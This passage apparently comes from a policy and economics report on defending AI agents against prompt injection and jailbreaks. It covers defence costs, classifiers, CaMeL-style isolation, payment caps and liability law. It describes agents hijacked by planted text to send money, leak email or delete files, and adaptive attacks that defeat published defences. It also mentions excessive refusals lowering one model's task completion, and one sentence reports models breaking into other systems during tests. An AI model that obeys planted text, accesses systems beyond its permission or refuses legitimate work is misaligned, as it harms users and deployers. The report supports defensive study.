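A more serious problem for language attacks is that Gordon and Loeb hold t constant. Their firm can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it can't affect whether anybody attacks. Real attackers may give up on an unprofitable target or move to it when other targets become harder. They also rewrite their texts, so spending that halves v this year may reduce it much less next year. The model omits this decay because it covers a single period. Attacks may also come in bursts, for instance after somebody publishes a working text, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to cover this.

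Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, added an attacker who watches the defender and then decides how often to try. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. The attacker stays away if s is no higher than

1 − e^(−c/G)

When c is much smaller than G, this is close to c/G, the break-even rate from the profit condition. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to push s down to that level the "Price of Deterrence". This spending removes the whole loss, so it can be worthwhile even when it far exceeds 37% of the expected loss.

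In one illustration, the defender could lose $100,000, the attacker could gain $70,000 and each attempt costs the attacker $3,500. The attacker gives up once s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, falls to 4.9%. Reducing s from 50% to that level costs the defender about $73,000 with the illustration's settings. The spending is worthwhile because an undeterred attacker would keep trying until the chance of at least one success was about 93%, an expected loss of about $93,000. Gordon and Loeb's limit, applied to a single attack with a 50% chance of success, would allow only about $18,400.

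Now suppose that an attempt costs $35, as it might for a language attack, and everything else stays the same. The attacker gives up only when s falls to 0.05%. By the same formula, lowering s that far would cost about $5.3 million and prevent a loss of only $100,000, so the defender would do better to spend nothing on making the attack harder. But if the defender could reduce the attacker's gain from $70,000 to $35, the attacker would give up at any success rate below 63%, including the existing 50%.

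These figures come from invented curves and assume an attacker who knows s exactly and cares only about money. But they show why cheap attacks change what a defender should buy. Training and filters reduce s. Restrictions on the agent reduce both G and the defender's own loss. Detection and recovery can also reduce both.

### Making attacks harder

Model makers can train a model to resist attacks, or add a classifier that blocks dangerous text. The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's, which defend against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked what users sent and another checked what the model wrote. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples built from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of requests in real use.

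*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper check. A simple probe reads the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. The new system's computing overhead is 3.5% of the earlier design's. If the earlier design still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8%. A company that spent $1 million a month on running its model would then pay about $8,000 for the check instead of $230,000.

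In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. The share of harmless requests it flagged can't be higher than that, and may be lower because some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous. The drop from 0.38% exaggerates the new design's improvement, because the earlier design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

The security benefit is harder to measure because serious weaknesses are now rare. Paid testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier one. The observed rate fell by nearly three-quarters, but because it rests on a single discovery, the new system's true rate could be as high as about 5.6 per 198,000 attempts at the 95% confidence level, which is above the earlier system's 3.7. Testing took 1,736 hours in total, although the successful attack took only 30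 hours.

These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't protect a bank's assistant from a planted payment reference. For prompt injection, the closest equivalent with published costs is the SecPO training, which multiplied the attacker's cost per success. Chen and colleagues trained their larger model in seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors, which would cost $224 at a hypothetical $4 per processor-hour. That figure excludes the training examples, which were reused and had taken much more computing to produce. The model's average score on six general benchmarks was 88.9% before the training and 89.1% after it, so the training did not measurably reduce the model's usefulness.

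In other models, resistance to attacks may come with refusals of legitimate work. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and excessive refusals explain much of Opus 5's lower score. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so the difference is eight tasks, but a company would soon notice if its agent refused one legitimate request in ten.

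*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to the defence they faced got past 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A company that relies on tests with fixed attacks may therefore pay far too much for a defence. Chen and colleagues' results for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training method, show how large the error can be.

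| | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 92% |
| Adaptive search, up to 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 3% |

A 92% reduction in a $400,000 expected loss would be worth about $367,000 a year, and a 3% reduction about $12,000. The right figure for a particular company depends on its attackers. The fixed test resembles an attack by someone who copies old texts from the internet, while the adaptive test resembles an attack by someone who can practise on their own account at the bank.

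### Restricting what an agent can do

Defences of this kind are designed to keep an attack harmless even when it fools a model. In CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, the model that controls the agent's tools receives the user's request but never the outside material. It writes a short program for the task before a second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and fills in the values that the program needs. Planted text can still corrupt those values, but it can't add a step such as sending an email to a stranger.

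This security means agents complete fewer tasks, because the controlling model must plan without seeing what it is working on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

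Most of that benefit went to weaker models. Without extra defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5. A company that uses a leading model might therefore give up 13 points of usefulness for a very small reduction in risk. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5, whereas CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

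The remaining 0.2% arose when one agent read a planted instruction as data but included it in a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a command. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send instructions and data separately, which stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average.

Newer designs are meant to give up less. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which one agent reads the untrusted material and sends short hints to another, which has the power to act. The hints are limited to 100 or 200 characters, on the theory that an attack on a strong model needs more. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

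| Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues let CaMeL retry a failed program fewer times than its designers did, which lowered its score from about 35%. They also used fixed attacks. In a separate test on software repairs, an attack built to defeat Twin Agent succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). Twin Agent also roughly doubled the running cost of those repairs and offers no formal guarantee.

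To compare these costs with the $147,000 limit, suppose a company's agents attempt 100,000 tasks a year and each failure takes $5 worth of an employee's time. A 13.4-point drop costs $67,000 a year, and the 31-point drop in the table costs $155,000, which is more than the limit. If an ordinary task costs 20 cents to run, doubling that adds $20,000 a year. Lost usefulness can therefore be the largest cost, although it never appears in a security budget. CaMeL also runs significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because it has to write, check and sometimes rewrite a program for each task.

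The details of a restriction matter more than the general idea. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that agents completed 64–75% fewer useful tasks under one permission system on three of four models, and that a simplified version of CaMeL's controls barely changed the attack success rate. Both were adapted for agents that type commands into a computer, so the results may not apply to the original systems. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a better result with limits enforced by the operating system, which stopped more attacks than CaMeL did and left the agent almost as useful as before.

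### Asking people for approval

Many companies require an employee to approve an agent's actions, but people quickly stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test with known dangerous commands, in which Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

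Suppose 50 employees each answer 100 approval requests a day and spend ten seconds on each. At $60 an hour and 230 working days, their time costs about $190,000 a year. If the approvals stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions, they would prevent about $54,000 of a $400,000 expected loss.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that reviews the commands automatically. It caught 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also says that business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes. However, Anthropic sells the product, and its most active customers may have been the first to switch, so the classifier may not have caused the whole increase. In an outside test of an earlier version, researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich found that it missed 81% of risky actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of safe ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude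 Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Their test used maintenance jobs with instructions of varying clarity, so its results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

A company can also run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from anything valuable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

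Human approval probably works better when requests are rare and important. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent proposes before it starts work, so they apparently read them, though some rejections may have nothing to do with safety. If the 50 employees approved one large payment a day instead of 100 small actions, the annual cost would fall to about $1,900, and they would have more reason to pay attention.

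### Why a cap can work where a filter fails

Suppose a hijacked agent can send $5,000 and each successful theft costs the attacker $35, the average that Chen and colleagues report for their trained model. The attacker makes $4,965 per theft. A filter that stops nine out of ten attacks raises the cost of a theft to $350, which still leaves a profit of $4,650. To remove the profit, the filter would have to stop 99.3% of the attacks that now succeed. A $30 cap on payments would remove the profit without stopping any attacks, because the attacker would lose $5 on every theft.

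This changes if the attacker can reuse the text. An attacker who spends $35 on text that works on 100 victims at no further cost collects $3,000. The highest safe cap is then the attacker's break-even take per victim, which is (c + F / n) ÷ p if the attacker expects no punishment.

The next table compares a text that cost $35 to find with one that cost $1,300, the rough estimate for the SecPO model including failed searches. The assumptions in both cases are that delivery costs two cents per target and that 1% of attempts end in a theft.

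| Targets | Highest safe cap, $35 text | Highest safe cap, $1,300 text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $37 | $1,302 |
| 1,000 | $5.50 | $132 |
| 10,000 | $2.35 | $15 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.00 | $2.13 |

Better training helps a company with 1,000 customers a great deal, because the company can then safely allow payments of $132 instead of $5.50. It makes almost no difference to a bank with a million customers. A bank can't limit its customers to two-dollar payments, so it also needs a limit on the total paid to each new recipient. It could hold all its assistants' payments to a new recipient once they total $1,000, which would make the $1,300 text unprofitable however many customers it fooled. To get around the limit, a thief would need more money mules.

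The software around the model has to enforce the cap, since an attacker's prompt could override a limit that exists only in the model's instructions. The cap also has to leave room for ordinary use, such as paying rent. A bank might therefore let the assistant make small payments alone but require the customer to confirm larger ones on a separate screen.

Losses from stolen information are harder to cap because information has no fixed price. A company can limit how many records an assistant may read in an hour, but one confidential contract may be worth more than 10,000 addresses. A spending cap also will not deter a spy or a vandal, although it limits what either can cost the victim.

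### Detection and recovery

If a company notices an attack early, the attacker reaches fewer targets. Suppose a planted text reaches 1,000 customers an hour, and 1% of them lose $50 each, for a total of $500 an hour. An attack that lasts 24 hours then costs $12,000, and one that lasts two hours costs $1,000. Monitoring that shortens attacks from 24 hours to two saves $11,000 per attack, so if it costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself when there are five such attacks a year.

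Fast detection can also make the attack unprofitable. After paying two cents for delivery, the attacker earns an average of 48 cents per target. If the text cost $1,300 to develop, the attacker breaks even after about 2,700 targets, which takes 2.7 hours. If the bank can reverse half of the thefts, the attacker needs about 5,700 targets, which gives the bank about twice as long to respond.

How quickly a company can respond to a new attack depends partly on how it changes its defences. Gavish explains that Google can respond to a new attack on its office products by changing central rules, such as those governing which tools an assistant may use one after another, which takes effect sooner than retraining a model. Google then generates variations of the attack and uses them to retrain its filters. Gavish doesn't say how long either step takes or how many attacks the rules stop.

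Monitoring may add little delay for users. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined a monitor for unusual behaviour with signed messages between agents, checks on incoming text and restricted permissions. Together, these defences reduced the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added about a quarter of a second to a 4.8-second task. The monitor ran in the background and added none of this delay, but a background monitor may detect a payment only after the agent has sent it.

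Recovery is easiest when a company plans for it before anything goes wrong. The company could hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep old versions of the files the agent edits, and use reversible payment methods. It is hard to find reliable figures for how quickly companies detect language attacks or how much they recover, so the case for this spending rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

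### Dividing the budget

There also seems to be no good public survey of what organisations spend on defence against language attacks. Many of the costs would be hard to separate, because they appear as computing bills, employees' time or work that agents fail to finish. Security vendors are the most likely to collect such figures, but they benefit if their customers believe everyone else is spending more. Without better data, nobody can say whether the typical company spends too much or too little.

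A company can still work out which defences to buy first. Suppose the firm with the $400,000 expected loss can spend $10,000 a year to limit its agents' payments, reducing its largest possible loss from $2 million to $200,000. If the chance of a successful attack stays at 20%, the expected loss falls to $40,000. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on spending for other defences then falls from $147,000 to about $14,700. A $100,000 filter that seemed worth buying before the limit would now lose money even if it stopped every attack.

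Many companies can't reduce their largest loss so cheaply, because their agents need access to valuable data to be useful. For them, a filter that stops only some attacks may still be worth its price. They should base its value on how well it stops attackers who adapt, and count the legitimate work it blocks as a cost.

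## Who is liable for the loss, and can that party prevent it?

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the US generally holds model makers liable for money stolen through a hijacked agent. The loss usually falls on the victim, a bank or the deployer. Deployers therefore have good reason to limit what their agents can do, but model makers have less reason to fix weaknesses that only they can fix.

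### When the party that could act doesn't pay

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. In his best-known example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but also lost less, because they had a reason to spend it well.

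Besides the attacker, four parties might prevent a loss from planted text.

| Party | What it can do | What that costs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to resist attacks, and add classifiers | A large fixed cost, spread over all its customers | It doesn't know what each customer's agent may do |
| Deployer | Limit payments and access to data, and watch for attacks | Often little money, but some lost usefulness | It usually can't retrain a model it rents |
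| User | Connect fewer accounts, and check unusual requests | Time and attention | Only the agent may see the planted text |
| Site or service that carried the text | Remove hidden passages and suspicious posts | Moderation, and the loss of some harmless posts | Planted text can look ordinary |

Users are a poor final safeguard. In Anthropic's test, people who had to approve an agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

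The carrier of the injected text usually pays nothing. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally bars lawsuits that treat a website as the publisher of other people's posts. EU law gives hosting companies a similar protection until they learn of illegal content. Removing these protections might achieve little, because website operators had planted four-fifths of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and a duty to moderate visitors' comments wouldn't stop operators from planting text on their own sites. In the bunq test, however, the text arrived in a payment description, so the bank was both carrier and deployer. It could have kept that field away from the model.

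### What buyers can't see

Competition would reward secure products if buyers could recognise them. Suppose half of the AI assistants on sale are well protected and worth $100 a year per employee, while the rest are worth $60 because of the risk. A protected assistant costs $85 to supply. Buyers who can't tell the two apart will pay about $80, so the maker of the protected one loses $5 on each sale. It will leave the market or stop paying for the protection, and the price will fall to $60. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this process in the market for used cars, and Anderson applied it to software.

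Several organisations publish attack success rates for leading models, which gives buyers of AI products some useful information. But a bank buys a whole assistant, and its security also depends on filters and permissions that those tests leave out. A test that uses only fixed attacks can also badly mislead buyers. Meta-SecAlign stopped 92% of fixed attacks but hardly any adaptive ones.

A seller could show confidence in its product by promising to pay for losses, because the promise would cost the seller of a weak product more. Model makers' contracts usually limit their liability instead. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months.

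Business contracts commonly cap the model maker's liability at a year's fees. If a deployer pays $50,000 a year for a model and loses $2 million in an attack, it bears at least 97.5% of the loss under such a cap. The cap doesn't bind people who didn't sign the contract, but an indemnity clause can make the deployer repay the model maker if one of them sues. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) describes a proposal for state legislatures that would void clauses forcing others to indemnify the developer of a leading model. Without some cap, though, a model maker might have to charge a small customer far more than $50,000 to cover a possible $2 million claim.

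### Two tests for who should act

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. The owner is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare B with the reduction in expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's model makes a similar comparison, but it counts only the firm's own loss, whereas Hand's L includes the losses of other people.

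In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and prevention most cheaply. That party pays even if it did nothing wrong, so it decides which precautions are worthwhile. Under Hand's test, a court decides, which would be difficult for language attacks because outsiders rarely know P, the probability of a loss.

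Suppose a shop's AI agent can issue refunds of up to $5,000, and customers trick it 20 times a year for an average of $4,000. Requiring an employee to approve refunds above $100 would cost $15,000 a year in staff time and reduce the annual loss from $80,000 to at most $2,000. The shop should require approval, since it would prevent at least $78,000 in losses a year.

The model maker could also prevent some of the loss. Suppose 1,000 such shops use its model, and spending $2 million on extra training would halve the number of successful tricks.

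| Precaution | Total cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $2 million | $40 million | $38 million |
| Refund limits only | $15 million | $78 million | $63 million |
| Both | $17 million | $79 million | $62 million |

Training looks well worth its $2 million cost if the shops don't limit their refunds, but once they do, it would prevent only $1 million of losses. The shops are the cheapest cost avoiders, even though limiting refunds costs more in total than training. If the model maker had to cover every loss, the shops would have little reason to limit refunds.

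Suppose 10,000 small firms use an assistant to summarise their email, and each expects to lose $1,000 a year because planted text makes it leak confidential messages. The firms can't cut off the assistant's access to email, because it needs to read email to do its job. A filter that stops 60% of the losses would cost each firm $2,000 a year and save it $600, so no firm should buy one. The model maker could build the same filter once for $3 million and save its customers $6 million a year. Liability for the losses would therefore lead the model maker to build the filter, but it would not lead the firms to buy their own.

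The model maker could also sell the filter without any change in the law, at $300–600 per firm, if the firms could tell that it worked. That wouldn't work for universal jailbreaks, because the people harmed by a jailbroken model's answers are often not the maker's customers.

### EU law: a wider duty with a large gap

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. If the technology is too complex for them to prove this in practice, a court can presume a defect or causal link that seems likely. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, or reduce it because a criminal contributed to the damage. A model can count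 as a component of another company's product, so a victim might be able to sue both the model maker and the company that sold the product.

But the directive leaves out most of the losses that language attacks are likely to cause. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. If planted text made an assistant delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but they couldn't use the directive to recover €5,000 that the assistant sent to a thief.

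Even for a covered loss, the claimant has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete resistance to prompt injection, because no model offers it. The family could reply that people don't expect an assistant to follow instructions in a stranger's email to delete their files.

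Other EU rules fill part of the gap. Banks must normally refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, and the customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Victims of a personal data leak can claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation from the organisation that controlled the data, often the deployer. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that the organisation must prove its precautions were appropriate, though a successful hack doesn't by itself prove they weren't. Companies that lose money or trade secrets must rely mainly on contracts and national law. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some negligence claims easier.

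Two further laws require companies to secure their products in advance.

| Law | Main security duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models against attack, protect them and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, for high-risk uses such as recruitment | Resist attempts to manipulate the system's output or behaviour | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products |
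| Cyber Resilience Act, for software and connected devices | Report flaws that attackers are using; sell products without known exploitable flaws and keep them updated | Reporting since 11 September 2026; other main duties from 11 December 2027 |

The dates for high-risk uses reflect a postponement that EU lawmakers agreed to in 2026. Many customer-service agents won't count as high-risk, even if they can spend money.

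The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include susceptibility to prompt injection. The Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities depends on an assessment of the product's risks, so regulators will probably look at whether the manufacturer has limited the damage, even though a literal reading might keep every product with a language model off the market. Fines for breaking these rules don't compensate victims, but a breach of a mandatory safety requirement can help them prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

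### US law: negligence and contract

In the US, a victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss. Many state courts don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. This "economic loss rule" is a serious obstacle to suing a model maker over stolen money. The deployer has a contract with the model maker, but it usually caps the model maker's liability.

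Companies that suffer an attack are often sued over it. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, cites Equifax and Change Healthcare, which were sued for failing to protect people's data. The software company SolarWinds, however, was not held liable for an attack that spread through its product in 2020. Surnow considers it unfair to punish a company that took reasonable care when its supplier was at fault, and finds no firm precedent for holding the supplier liable.

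The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against careless companies. In 2003 it reached a settlement with the clothing company Guess, whose website was vulnerable to SQL injection. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that deployers should likewise have a duty to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection. The comparison is imperfect, because parameterised queries are an inexpensive and nearly complete defence against SQL injection, so failing to use them is easy to call unreasonable. For prompt injection, a court would have to decide which partial defences a deployer should have used. The clearest case of negligence may be a deployer that lets an agent make unlimited payments when a simple cap would do.

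A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, and the customer had reasonably relied on its answer. Someone who manipulates a car dealer's AI agent into offering a car for a dollar would find it much harder to claim reasonable reliance.

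California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* explains that defendants can still argue that they took ordinary care or couldn't have foreseen the harm. A model maker could therefore argue that it trained its model as well as anyone knew how.

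Some scholars would go further and treat a company's AI agent like an employee, whose wrongs the employer must pay for. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that employers are liable in this way only when the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent currently has no legal duties to break.

### When the agent sends the money

When money is stolen, payment rules may matter more than negligence law. Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, an American consumer who promptly reports a stolen card or password loses at most $50 to transfers that someone else made without authority, and the bank bears the rest.

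Liability depends on who makes the transfer. If a phishing message in a banking app tricks a customer into revealing a password and the thief makes the transfer, it is unauthorised and the bank normally has to refund it. If the message persuades the customer to make the transfer, the customer has authorised it and usually has no right to a refund under the Act.

It is unclear who is liable when a hijacked agent makes the transfer. The Act doesn't protect customers against transfers by someone they gave access to until they tell the bank that person is no longer authorized. A bank could argue that an outside shopping agent is like such a person. The customer could reply that the agent was only a tool, and that the thief who planted the text initiated the payment. The customer's argument looks stronger when the bank supplied the agent.

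Businesses have less protection. Under state rules for commercial transfers, a company generally bears the loss if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. An AI agent with valid credentials could easily satisfy that procedure while sending the company's money to a thief.

Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The receiving bank holds the money mule's account, so it can sometimes stop a theft that neither the customer nor the AI model's developer could.

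### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would make it easier to recover losses from model makers, but none is law. On 19 November 2026, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create federal safety requirements, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

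A fuller discussion draft followed, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its effect on language attacks would depend on how "unintended" and "third party" are defined. A hijacked agent's action would presumably count as unintended because the developer didn't intend it, even though the attacker did. A bank's own customer is less clearly a third party than a stranger who receives malicious software from someone else's hijacked agent. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

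The other proposals differ in whom they would help.

- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that it would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, including those in contracts between developers and deployers.
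- A draft by Senate negotiators would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. Depending on its wording, it might displace rules such as California's.

The AI LEAD Act, as posted on Congress.wiki, requires anyone claiming a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Results like those from the SecPO tests could provide that proof, since the training made successful attacks much rarer without measurably reducing the model's usefulness. CaMeL would be harder to call a reasonable alternative for every product, because agents using it completed markedly fewer tasks.

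### Is persuading an agent a computer crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone breaks this law by entering an area of a computer that is closed to them, but not by misusing an area that is open to them.

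Khanna argues that this test does not cover indirect prompt injection, because neither the attacker nor the agent accesses anything off-limits to them. The attacker writes on their own web page, and the agent reads the page and then opens files that its user has allowed it to open.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered whether an AI agent can access a computer at all. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it was the user who accessed Amazon. The appeals court cancelled a lower court's order to keep the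 assistant off the site, which had been on hold during the appeal.

The case involved no language attack, but both sides in a future prosecution could use it. The defence could argue that the agent's user, not the attacker, accessed the computer. Prosecutors could reply that if an agent is a tool, whoever is directing it at that moment is accessing the computer. The ruling was also preliminary and limited to its facts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the court left open whether a more autonomous or differently designed agent would change the result.

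Other offences may fit planted text better. Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage. Khanna doubts that ordinary language qualifies, but "information" is a broad word. The damage requirement may be harder to meet, since the statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Text that makes an agent delete files would meet that definition, but text that makes it copy a contract might not. California's computer-crime law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission, which seems to fit an indirect attack well.

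Jailbreaks are different because the user has permission to talk to the model. An essay in Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system by prompt injection, in which it includes getting the system to produce forbidden content, is a crime under the CFAA. On this view, the model's restrictions mark the limits of the user's authorisation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls this a stretch, since the user only asks questions and doesn't bypass a password or any restriction in code. That reading seems closer to *Van Buren*. A refusal that depends on how somebody phrases a question is a poor example of a closed gate, although the comparison would fit much better if an attack got another customer's records out of a shared assistant.

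Even if the CFAA doesn't apply, a thief may face charges of federal wire fraud, which requires a scheme to get money or property by deception but not unauthorised access. The offence easily covers an attack like the one on bunq's assistant, in which a person would have to believe a false message. It is less clear whether it covers an attack that deceives only software. In 2025 a federal judge acquitted Avraham Eisenberg of wire fraud after he took about $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets, because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false statement to the platform. Someone who plants a false command in an agent's input would be easier to accuse of lying, but the defence would probably cite Eisenberg's acquittal.

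Stolen instructions may also count as trade secrets. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend thinks courts would probably treat prompt injection as an improper way of obtaining them, though no court has settled the point.

No court seems to have ruled publicly on whether planting text for somebody else's agent is unauthorised access. This uncertainty only slightly lowers S, the expected punishment in the profit condition, for thieves, because they can face fraud charges and are often hard to find anyway. Victims may gain little from the right to sue under the CFAA, because it normally requires losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and a customer who lost $50 would fall far short of that alone.

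The deployer of a hijacked agent is unlikely to have committed the crime of unauthorized access, because it didn't intend the access. Intent is also central when an agent breaks into another company's systems without any outside attacker, as OpenAI and Anthropic models did during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply to the developers in such cases.

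### Researchers with good intentions

Legal uncertainty affects researchers more than thieves, because researchers publish under their own names. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind the states or prevent a company from suing.

Breaking a website's terms of service is probably not enough for a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academics wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by submitting false information, which the sites' terms forbade. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in 2020 that violating such terms wouldn't by itself be a crime under the Act. A site's owner could still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

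The Federation of American Scientists objects that AI companies' terms forbid outsiders to test for dangerous jailbreaks, so neither the government nor independent researchers can check the companies' claims. The bounties for universal jailbreaks have since allowed some testing, but only by selected researchers who agree to secrecy. This adds to the buyers' problem, because a company that controls who may test its model and publish the results also controls much of what buyers learn about it.

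Researchers can reduce their risk by attacking only their own accounts and data, or a copy of the system, as Adnan Khan did with Cline. A legal protection could be limited to researchers who test this way and promptly report any flaw in private. It would need to cover contract claims as well as criminal charges, because the terms of service are a more certain obstacle than criminal law.

### Should developers pay?

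The main argument for holding developers liable is that they can take precautions nobody else can. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would treat the developer of a leading model as its manufacturer, on the grounds that others often can't test the model or add safeguards. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability encourages companies to look for risks before release. Both arguments apply well to the 10,000 email users, who had no affordable way to protect themselves.

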